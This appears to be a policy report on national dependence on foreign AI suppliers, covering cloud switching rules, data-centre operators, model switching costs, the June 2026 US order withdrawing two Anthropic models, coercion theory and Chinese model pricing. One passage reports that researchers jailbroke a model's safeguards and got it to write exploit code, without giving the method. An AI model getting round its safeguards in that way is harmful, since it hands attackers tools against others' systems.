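The European Union has made switching cloud providers a legal right. Under its Data Act, providers may charge departing customers no more than the direct cost of the move, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it at all. They can't require more than two months' notice. If a quick move is technically impossible, the old provider can extend the transition to as much as seven months but must keep the service running. Sellers of software services must also offer open interfaces free of charge.

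The law leaves several barriers in place. Providers can still charge penalties for ending a contract early if they disclose them beforehand, and they don't have to share trade secrets or develop new technology to help a customer leave. Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from the ban on switching charges, which may matter for large government systems. The European Commission has also proposed looser switching rules for some older contracts, though the ban on switching charges would still cover those contracts, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal*.

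Hogg and Bulla (2026) argue in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* that abolishing egress fees does little for competition, and that lawmakers should address how big cloud companies bundle their products. The CMA's figures support their claim about the fees. AI coding agents may help competition more than abolishing the fees would, since much of the cost of switching providers is programming work, which the CMA expects the agents to reduce "at least to a degree".

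None of these rules would help much in a sudden cut-off. A customer losing $200,000 a day would lose about $42 million if it needed the full seven months to rebuild, compared with $6 million for the company that had to replace only a model. In practice it would restore the most urgent services first, but it could do this only if it had kept copies of its data outside the supplier's cloud.

### Who runs the data centres

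Much of this exposure depends on which company operates the machines, even when they stand in the customer's own capital. Richardson and colleagues searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries by asking an AI search tool the same question about each one. They used ordinary searches and industry databases when the tool gave no clear answer, and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted any company that ran a facility or provided cloud services from it as an operator. Few projects disclose how many chips they contain, so they used investment as a proxy for computing power.

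| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (other countries) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these include the largest ones and account for about half of the investment. Some projects have no known operator, so the American share of investment could range from 48%, if none of those operators are American, to 84%, if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75%.

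The Chinese figures are probably too low, because there is little public information about data centres in China. Outside China, Chinese companies ran only 1% of data centres, measured by investment. They were the only identified operators in eight countries, while American companies were the only ones in 26. Only five countries (Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia) had both Chinese and American operators.

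Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, so the review misses the large deals of 2025 and 2026. It also includes planned projects that may never be built. About 12% of the projects had reported delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks.

#### How far a government's orders reach

A state normally has authority over what happens on its own territory. It can also make rules for its own companies abroad under the nationality principle, as the United States does in the CLOUD Act. Richardson and colleagues argue that Washington could use this authority over American operators to regulate chips already running, whereas export controls mostly affect future deliveries.

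They combine their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States:

> 54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76%

This estimate implies that American law could reach about three-quarters of the world's computing capacity, which is probably too high. The calculation applies the American share in the sample to all capacity outside the United States, including capacity in China that the review largely missed, where American operators are likely to be rarer. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that the figure may be too high and call it an initial estimate.

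A company may also disobey a government that has a legal claim over it, because the host country may issue a contrary order. The outcome will depend on which government the company fears more and what agreements exist between the two. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU if handing it over would break European law. That provision covers only access to data, so it doesn't stop a foreign government from ordering a company to suspend its service.

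Domestic operators are the least exposed to such orders, but measured by investment, they ran only 11% of the projects the review found and 19% of the AI projects. Local data centres have therefore given many countries less legal control than their governments hoped.

### Closed models

Customers on OpenRouter can switch models by editing one line of text. Zhang and colleagues used the platform's weekly data from February 2024 to October 2026 to measure how long each version of a model keeps its share of revenue. A leading version loses half of its share within 12 weeks and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival developers gain about four-fifths of the lost share.

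The market grew so fast that a typical leading version still on sale after a year earned almost as much in dollars as before. Much of the decline in its share therefore reflects new spending that went elsewhere. But the share also fell within individual applications, so their developers were moving work to newer models. The pace depends on the task. A leading version's share halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play. In translation it does not decline, perhaps because older models already translate well enough.

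OpenRouter attracts developers who want to be able to switch, so these figures are best read as showing how fast users switch when almost nothing stands in the way. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies with carefully tested systems to switch more slowly, and a government department would probably resemble those companies.

#### Price and quality

Customers seem readier to leave for a better model than for a cheaper one. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, though they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) puts the open models at about 90% of the closed models' performance and attributes the premium to reliability, integration and customers' wish to avoid migration costs. Migration costs can hardly explain much of the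 premium on a platform where switching takes one line of code. The last 10% of performance may be worth a lot to a programmer who has to fix every mistake.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that a model priced 10% lower was used only about 0.5% to 0.7% more. This compares different models, and expensive models tend to be better, so it probably understates how customers would respond if only a model's price fell. Even so, the result shows why the 23-day example, which assumes that the two models are equally good, is a special case. Buyers have often paid much more for a model they considered better.

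#### Prompts, tests and agents

Prompts, the instructions a developer writes for a model, are one source of switching costs. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to their essential parts and tried each one on several other models, where most still worked. Prompts optimised for one model transfer less well. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), they lowered another model's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average compared with its usual instructions. A developer who switches models can therefore expect a working system, but will have to repeat the tuning that improved the old one.

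Testing often takes more effort than rewriting. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company that had to replace the model in a system handling 5.3 million chats a month across six regions, mostly for call-centre staff. The company had to check that the new model still gave good answers in several languages, responded fast enough in every region and didn't cost much more. The ministry would need similar checks before using a new model to answer questions about vaccines.

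But customers have to do much of this work even if they stay. Developers stop serving a model version after a median of sixteen months, according to Zhang and colleagues. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that when one team moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, its prompts grew from a few lines to a page. A customer that has to rewrite and retest every year or so anyway can include a rival's model in the same tests for little extra money, so each retirement gives it a chance to leave.

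Agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in many steps, are harder to switch to another model because small differences in reliability add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish a 50-step task without an error about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 98% per step, the figure drops to 36%. A replacement that looks almost as good in short tests may therefore fail much more often in an agent until engineers adjust the tools and instructions around it. As governments hand more work to agents, closed models may become harder to replace.

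Members of the public seem to move freely between chatbots. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, only 17.6% of 170 active users relied on a single service. Stored conversations and personal settings don't transfer easily, which may discourage some people from switching.

The supplier of a closed model can do serious harm by withdrawing it, because the service stops at once. A prepared customer can recover in hours or days if an adequate substitute exists, but in fields such as cyber defence there may be none.

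### Open-weight models

Switching is generally easiest when the ministry uses an open-weight model through an inference provider. It can run the same weights on another host and keep its prompts and most of its tests, because the model hasn't changed. It will have to connect its application to the new service, and its hosting bill may change.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a user's own data, creates a stronger tie because the changes it makes to the parameters fit only the model the user started from. If Alibaba published no more open versions of Qwen, a team that had adapted Qwen to its national language would have to choose a new base model and repeat the training. It could reuse its texts and test questions, and collecting those usually takes more effort than the training. Switching might cost a few million dollars, which would be a lot for a ministry but affordable for many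 states.

Customers also get used to a version that works. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined requests to hosted open-weight models and found that older versions stayed in use alongside newer ones. It suggests that customers choose a model partly because they have already integrated it, but its data come from one period and can't show how long customers stay with a model.

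### Which layers can hold a customer for years

| Layer | Cost of leaving | Effect if the supplier withdraws | Basis for lasting dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High until the machines wear out | Capacity declines over years | Strong while alternatives are scarce |
| Cloud services | High, and rises with use | Immediate, and may take months to repair | Strong |
| Closed models | Low for chatbots, higher for agents | Immediate, but often quick to repair | Weak unless one developer is far ahead |
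| Open-weight models | Low, higher after fine-tuning | Existing copies keep working | Weak |

This supports part of the case for exporting the American stack. Early cloud sales can keep customers for many years, because customers keep building on the services they bought. Early chip sales keep customers for one hardware generation, and whether they return depends largely on what Huawei and others can offer by then. Early sales of a closed model do very little to keep customers, who may choose again within months.

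The warning that free Chinese models will make other countries dependent on China is less well founded. If such dependence forms, it will come mostly from the Chinese cloud services and chips that countries buy alongside the models, as it does with American suppliers.

Better coding agents may make it much cheaper to rebuild an application for another cloud or rewrite CUDA routines for another chip. They would do less to help a country that can't buy enough chips from another supplier.

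## What happened when a supplier restricted access

Customers lose access to a closed model as soon as the supplier withdraws it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to its two newest models, and by that night no customer anywhere could use them. The models came back on 1 July. The episode showed that Washington can take an American model away from foreign users within hours. Other cases are better evidence of whether it would do so to put pressure on them.

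### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way round Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

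Officials spent hours on the morning of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. But David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that they issued the order reluctantly after he refused, according to Fortune (2026).

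The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and Fable's users lost access by about 10 p.m. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as an instruction to suspend access by any foreign national, including the company's foreign employees. Wong and colleagues wrote that it restricted the models to US nationals. The order's wording differs slightly from both descriptions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In export law, a foreign citizen with permanent residence in the United States is not a "foreign person", so these residents could have kept access. An American working in Paris might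 have lost it, because the order also covered destinations.

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its older models kept running.

Over the weekend more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, but kept the requirement for Fable. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the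 controls on both models.

| Dates | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Open to the public | Selected cyber-defence partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | Open to the public worldwide | Approved US organisations, with other partners to follow |

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

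The shutdown lasted about 18 days. A company losing $200,000 a day without a model would have lost $3.6 million, but few customers can have been in that position, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and they could go back to the older Anthropic model they had used the week before. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had already built the new models into their work and had to stop mid-task. The loss was probably most serious for the cyber-defence teams using Mythos, since no older model matched it. Far more customers would have been in trouble if Commerce had withdrawn all of Anthropic's models, or one they had relied on for a year.

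### Whether Commerce had the power to issue it

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but never one this broad. Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation allows Commerce to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers at Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these provisions against every foreign person, according to the firm's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

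The main legal doubt is whether answering a question over the internet exports anything. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. A Fable user sees only the answers, not the model's parameters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the likely reply that a rival could send the model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a process called distillation. But engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the export rules still don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

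These doubts gave customers little protection. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had been without Fable for eleven days when it asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A foreign health ministry running a chatbot would be in a worse position, since it would have to sue in another country's courts.

### The American defence

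American officials describe the order as a short security measure. Lutnick wrote that the models might be diverted to military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He added that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to.

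*The Anthropic episode*, by the French law professor Christakis, makes the best case for Washington. It rejects the claim of many European politicians that the United States used a "kill switch" against Europe. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. When the company refused, export control was the only legal tool they could use immediately, and export law applies mainly to foreigners. On this view, the distinction between Americans and foreigners came from the statute, and Washington was content to see the models go offline at home too.

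This explains the shutdown well but the restoration less well. American organisations were the first customers to get Mythos back. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners, so allied cyber-defence teams waited longer than American ones for a tool both had been using. Commerce may simply have found American organisations easier to vet, but an ally planning its defences has to expect that they will regain access first next time too.

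The danger is also in dispute. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the code for exploiting the one flaw. If so, the order denied Chinese military intelligence little that a Chinese company wasn't already offering. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. Earlier in the year, the government had also put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That history makes it harder to rule out a political motive, though the target would have been Anthropic rather than its foreign customers.

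### An email account and a delayed chip order

Sanctions can also cut off a single user's access. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person listed. American companies generally may not provide services to someone under sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

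Microsoft said that it had been in contact with the ICC throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, and that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court as a whole. Both accounts can be true, because one official can lose his mailbox while his colleagues keep theirs. Microsoft's statement did not say who decided to disconnect him. The distinction was only partly reassuring for the court, since Washington could add more of its staff to the sanctions list, and later did. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the ICC would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German package.

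In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates reached an agreement that would let it import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, but it had to wait for them because each shipment still needed an American licence. Bloomberg reported in October that the US Commerce Department had issued the first licences, after the Emirates made plans to match the chips with investment in the United States. Those licences did not cover G42, the Emirati company at the centre of the project. In November the department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

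The restriction delayed the chips but did not stop any machine in the Emirates from working during those months. Such a delay is expensive for a buyer that has already committed money to buildings and power. This is a much clearer example of leverage than the Anthropic order, because the US government wanted something from the buyer and held back the chips until it had made progress towards getting it.

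### China's draft export controls

China's government has similar powers over its own companies, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries using Chinese open-weight models as insurance against US restrictions would be exposed if Beijing also restricted access. It might do so, for example, if attackers used Chinese models against Chinese interests. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes how the draft would treat different ways of supplying these technologies.

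| How a foreign user gets the Chinese model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or API | Not covered |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Exempt |
| By downloading a new open-source release that uses listed technology | Simplified licensing |
| From a Chinese company that deploys a restricted model abroad | Covered by the controls |

The American order cut off a hosted service, which the Chinese draft would not restrict. The health ministry could keep sending questions to a Chinese API, and the draft would not affect any open-weight model already on its server. However, the ministry might face a licence delay if it hired a Chinese company to install a restricted model in its own data centre. Buyers usually choose that arrangement for more independence, but here it would bring them under Beijing's control rules.

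The treatment of new open releases matters more for most countries. Even simplified licensing would give officials a say over the next version of a model. How strict this is will depend on the final list and on how quickly officials approve releases. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse, which is similar to the reason Washington gave in June.

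Until a final list comes into force, companies have to register exports of technologies on the draft list in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Registration alone doesn't stop a sale, but it lets Beijing see who is buying what. China has not yet withdrawn an AI model from foreign customers in the way Washington did. But it has used export controls on other inputs, including a ban on gallium shipments to the United States in December 2024, so the risk isn't purely theoretical.

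### A model of economic coercion

Three economists, Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, have worked out when such threats pay and how their targets respond. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024) sets out a model of a dominant state, which they call a hegemon, whose companies supply inputs that other countries need. In simplified form it works like this:

1. Other governments move first. They can use taxes, subsidies or rules to push their companies towards the hegemon's inputs or away from them.
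2. The hegemon then makes demands. It might want money, a change of policy or a promise to stop buying from a rival, and it threatens to withdraw its inputs from anyone who refuses.
3. Each target compares the cost of giving in with the cost of losing the inputs, and gives in if that is cheaper.
4. Knowing this, the hegemon asks for as much as the target will bear.
5. Governments foresee the demands, so at the first step they buy less from the hegemon than they would if they trusted it.

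The limit on what the hegemon can extract is:

> cost of the concession ≤ value of output with the inputs − value of output without them

Anything a country does to reduce its losses from being cut off, such as keeping a backup model, also reduces what it can be made to give up. But AI services, like payment networks, tend to become more useful as more people build on them. When one country moves away from the dominant country's system, this makes the system a little less valuable to the others and gives them more reason to leave. Each government may be acting sensibly for itself, yet together they can end up with a more fragmented and expensive world than any of them wanted.

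The model also implies that power rises steeply as a supplier approaches a monopoly. Suppose buyers spend a share *s* of their budget for some service on the hegemon's version, and that their willingness to substitute between versions, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, is 3. Under a standard formula, losing the hegemon's version multiplies the cost of the same service by 1 ÷ √(1 − *s*):

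> *s* = 90%: cost rises to 3.2 times its old level
> *s* = 75%: cost rises to 2.0 times
> *s* = 50%: cost rises to 1.4 times

Reducing one supplier's share from 90% to 75% removes more than half of the extra cost, while a further reduction to 50% removes less than a third of the original extra cost. A country that depends almost entirely on one supplier can therefore greatly reduce its potential loss by adding a fairly small second source. The elasticity of 3 is only an illustration. The true elasticity is probably lower in the first weeks after a cut-off, when users have little time to adapt, and this makes the loss larger.

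The main assumption is that the hegemon would carry out its threat. Withdrawing a product also hurts the sales and reputation of the hegemon's own companies, so a target might reasonably ignore the threat. Anthropic was worth more than $900 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public when the Commerce Department shut off its newest models. Because officials accepted that much disruption at home over a disputed jailbreak, any threat they make against a foreign government will be more credible.

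The Emirates' wait for chips fits the model closely, with investment as the concession. The June order fits it only if Anthropic is the target. Officials made a demand, Anthropic refused, the government acted, and the company then gave the government commitments on testing and reporting. Foreign governments received no demand, so they had no concession to offer in return for the models. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for new models. Those tools give the government leverage over developers, but using them also harms foreign users.

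The model needs some adjustment for the International Criminal Court, because coercion works poorly when complying would threaten the target's purpose. In the simplest version, targets accept any demand that would harm them less than refusing, so the hegemon never has to carry out its threats. The court refused, presumably because it valued its independence more than any software, and it later reduced its reliance on Microsoft.

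### What changed after June

Politicians reacted quickly. Christakis lists French politicians, from Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left to Jordan Bardella on the far right, who treated the order as proof of dangerous dependence. Bardella called for support for the French developer Mistral. A European Commission spokesman said the order further illustrated the need for technological sovereignty. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were now looking to less erratic suppliers, but there is much less evidence that they have moved their spending.

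Several developments that look like responses to the Anthropic order began before it. In February 2026, four months before the order, CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) described countries hedging against the chance that Washington would restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. The ICC's change of software came even earlier. The founding members of the China-led WAICO signed up five weeks after the order, but China had proposed the organisation a year before. Chinese open-weight models were ahead on OpenRouter in July, but they had overtaken American open models in users' rankings by the end of 2025.

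The coercion model predicts this sequence, since governments in it reduce their exposure before a threat arrives. The sequence also makes the effect of the June order hard to measure. A useful test would compare how much Anthropic's American and foreign customers spent before and after 12 June. Both groups lost the same models for about the same time, so a larger fall in spending among foreign customers would suggest that they were worried about being cut off because they were foreign. The comparison would work best among large companies and governments, because OpenRouter's customers change models every few months anyway.

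The clearest change so far is in how American developers release their models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that developers besides Anthropic now let the government approve who may use their strongest models. A delayed launch does less harm than a withdrawal, because nobody has yet built anything on the model. But it is harder for outsiders to notice, and a foreign bank or hospital could spend weeks with weaker defences than the approved American organisations using the new model.

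At least one government, Qatar's, has since committed itself more deeply to American technology. In November, five months after the order, it made a chip deal and accepted American monitoring as a condition. It may still have been wary of losing access. Chips already installed in a data centre keep working even if American licensing decisions later change, so a cautious buyer might respond to the Anthropic order by relying less on American APIs and buying more American hardware.

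## Are Chinese model prices subsidised, and can they last?

A buyer who switches from an American API to a Chinese one escapes Washington's licensing decisions and usually pays less. Brad Smith of Microsoft has said that Chinese subsidies help make the low prices possible. If he is right, a country that builds on Chinese models needs to know who pays the difference and what would happen if they stopped. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now publish accounts. Customers of both companies pay more than it costs to run the models, while investors fund most of the research. The state also helps, but very little of its help is visible in the accounts.

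### Prices per token and per task

Developers charge less for the tokens a model reads (input) than for those it writes (output). The table gives list prices at the end of January 2026, in dollars per million tokens. The last column combines the two prices, assuming three input tokens for each output token. This ratio reproduces Luong's figures for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2.

| Model | Developer's country | Input | Output | Combined |
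|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | United States | 5.00 | 25.00 | 10.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 1.75 | 14.00 | 4.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 2.00 | 12.00 | 4.50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 0.60 | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | China | 0.60 | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The cheapest American model in the table cost almost four times as much as the most expensive Chinese one. Z.ai's average API price rose by about 101% between the start of 2026 and the end of August, according to the company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). American labs cut their prices in August. Halving the January price of GPT-5.2 and doubling that of Kimi K2.5 would close the gap between them, bringing both to about $2.40, though no actual pair of models moved in exactly this way.

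The American price cuts also make a low Chinese price weaker evidence of a subsidy. Unless investors are paying for them, the cuts suggest that some American prices had been well above the cost of serving customers. Not all Chinese prices are rising, either. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2, and the new model outperforms GLM-5.2 in Z.ai's own tests.

Buyers care more about the cost of a finished piece of work:

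> cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

A cheaper model often loses part of its advantage here, because it writes more before reaching an answer or fails more often. Suppose GPT-5.2 uses 100,000 tokens on each attempt at a programming task and succeeds 80% of the time, while Kimi K2.5 uses 180,000 and succeeds 70% of the time. At January's prices:

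> GPT-5.2: 0.1 × $4.81 ÷ 0.8 ≈ $0.60
> Kimi K2.5: 0.18 × $1.20 ÷ 0.7 ≈ $0.31

The American model costs four times as much per token but only about twice as much per completed task. These token counts and success rates are illustrative. But when NIST tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it found that OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

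Cost per task can also stay flat while token prices rise. Z.ai cites figures from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that scores models on a set of tasks, to show that the GLM models improved from 32 to 60 on the firm's index in about eleven months while the cost per task stayed at around $0.20. Since the average token price doubled in 2026, the newer models probably need fewer tokens per task. GLM-5.3-Flash costs about $0.045 per task.

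### Efficient design and busy chips

A developer can charge low prices without a subsidy if it runs its models efficiently. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters but uses only 18 billion of them, less than 6%, to produce each token. The computation per token depends mainly on the number of parameters used, so this design, called a mixture of experts, makes a large model much cheaper to run. American labs use it too, though they rarely publish the size of their closed models.

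The cost per token also depends on how busy the chips are, because a rented accelerator costs the same when it is idle. Take one that costs $2 an hour and can generate 2,000 tokens a second:

> busy 80% of the time: $2 ÷ 5.76 million tokens ≈ $0.35 per million
> busy 20% of the time: $2 ÷ 1.44 million tokens ≈ $1.39 per million

American export controls made good chips harder to get, but they may also have pushed Chinese companies towards low running costs, because a developer with too few chips and plenty of customers will keep its machines busy.

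In March 2025, DeepSeek calculated that renting all the chips that served its users would cost $87,072 a day. If it had sold every token at the full price of its R1 model, revenue would have been $562,027 a day. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, would have been about 85%. DeepSeek's actual revenue was much lower, because its app was free and many API customers paid less than the R1 price. But the calculation shows that a price far below OpenAI's could cover the cost of serving a customer.

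The margins that companies actually earn are thinner. UBS, a Swiss bank, estimates margins of 20% to 40% on API sales. Z.ai earned 24.6% on its API business in the first half of 2026, up from −0.4% a year earlier. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives a margin of 17.9% for the whole company, which also sells consumer apps.

Z.ai reports that its cost of generating a token had fallen by 80% since the beginning of the year, helped by a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips, but this is hard to reconcile with its accounts. In 2025 it spent about 81 yuan on serving customers for every 100 yuan of API revenue. If the price had doubled and the cost had fallen by 80% on all its traffic, it would have spent about 16 yuan for every 201 yuan of revenue, a margin of 92%. Most likely, both changes came late in the period and the cheaper chips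 served only part of the traffic. If so, the margin should be much higher in the second half of the year.

Open weights allow a further check on running costs, because American inference providers host Chinese models too. These hosts pay American electricity prices and get no Chinese vouchers. If several of them can profitably sell a Chinese model at about its developer's price, that price covers the cost of running it. The check can't settle whether the price also covers training, which the hosts didn't pay for. Some hosts may also be selling at a loss, funded by their investors.

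### The price war at home

Competition within China has kept margins thin. In May 2024 DeepSeek released a model at about 1 yuan per million input tokens. Within weeks Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97% and Baidu made two models free. Foreign customers benefited because developers offered them similar prices.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can pay for a price war from their profits in shopping, advertising and games. They may also accept losses on models to attract customers to their clouds. Z.ai and MiniMax have no such businesses to draw on. But Alibaba is one of MiniMax's largest shareholders and, through subsidiaries, one of its five largest suppliers, according to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The report doesn't disclose the terms of supply. If Alibaba sold MiniMax computing power below the market price, MiniMax's costs would look lower than they really are. Such a discount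 would be a private subsidy, and Alibaba could stop it for purely commercial reasons.

The price war cannot fully explain MiniMax's prices, because MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026. The price war also hasn't forced every developer to keep cutting prices. Z.ai doubled its average API price while its customers' token use rose more than fortyfold. Better models explain this more easily than a campaign to win the market at any price, and customers were evidently willing to pay more for them.

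### What investors pay for

Research spending accounts for most of the losses at Z.ai and MiniMax. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai had revenue of 953.9 million yuan (about $142 million) and a gross profit of 251.6 million yuan, and it spent 2,131 million yuan on research and development. MiniMax had revenue of $116.6 million, a gross profit of $20.8 million and research spending of $296.9 million. The table shows each company's costs as a multiple of its revenue.

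| Costs included | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Serving customers and research | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| The same, plus selling and administration | 3.3 | 3.9 |

For Z.ai, the second row works out as:

> (702.3 + 2,131.2) ÷ 953.9 ≈ 3.0

To cover both serving and research costs with the same volume of sales, Z.ai would have had to charge about three times as much, and MiniMax 3.4 times as much. But many customers would have left before prices tripled.

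But a growing company can also cover its research by selling more, because training a model costs the same whether a thousand or a million customers use it. At its current gross margin, Z.ai would need about 8.5 times its present revenue to pay for its current research (2,131 ÷ 251.6). Its revenue grew fivefold in a year. MiniMax would need about fourteen times its present revenue because its margin is lower.

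These ratios are improving. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai's serving and research costs were 8.9 times its revenue, and MiniMax's were 5.0 times. Both companies have kept increasing their research spending, so the improvement comes from sales growth. It will continue only if revenue keeps growing faster than the cost of building the next model.

Investors have been willing to wait for profits. In July 2026 Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion (about 27.2 billion yuan), enough to cover more than six years of losses at the rate of the first half of the year. The sale increased its number of shares by only about 4%. It had also planned to raise 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026).

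In the same month, MiniMax raised HK$9.5 billion from shares and HK$6.5 billion from bonds, about $2.1 billion in total and more than five times its first-half loss. The bonds fall due in 2027, and holders can exchange them for shares at HK$335 each, but MiniMax had just sold shares for HK$268. If the share price stays below HK$335, most holders will want their money back, and MiniMax will have to repay them within about a year.

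### How much the state contributes

Governments in China give AI developers some help directly, but much of their support goes first to data centres or customers.

| Form of support | Known size | Who receives it first |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper electricity | Up to half off the bills of some large data centres | Operators using Chinese chips |
| Computing vouchers | 600 million yuan in a Shanghai programme of July 2025 | Companies that rent computing power |
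| Paid API access | 300 million yuan of model vouchers in the same programme | Customers of AI models |
| Grants | No separate figure in the half-year accounts of Z.ai or MiniMax | Developers |
| State-backed funds | 60 billion yuan in a national AI fund set up in January 2025 | Companies the funds invest in |

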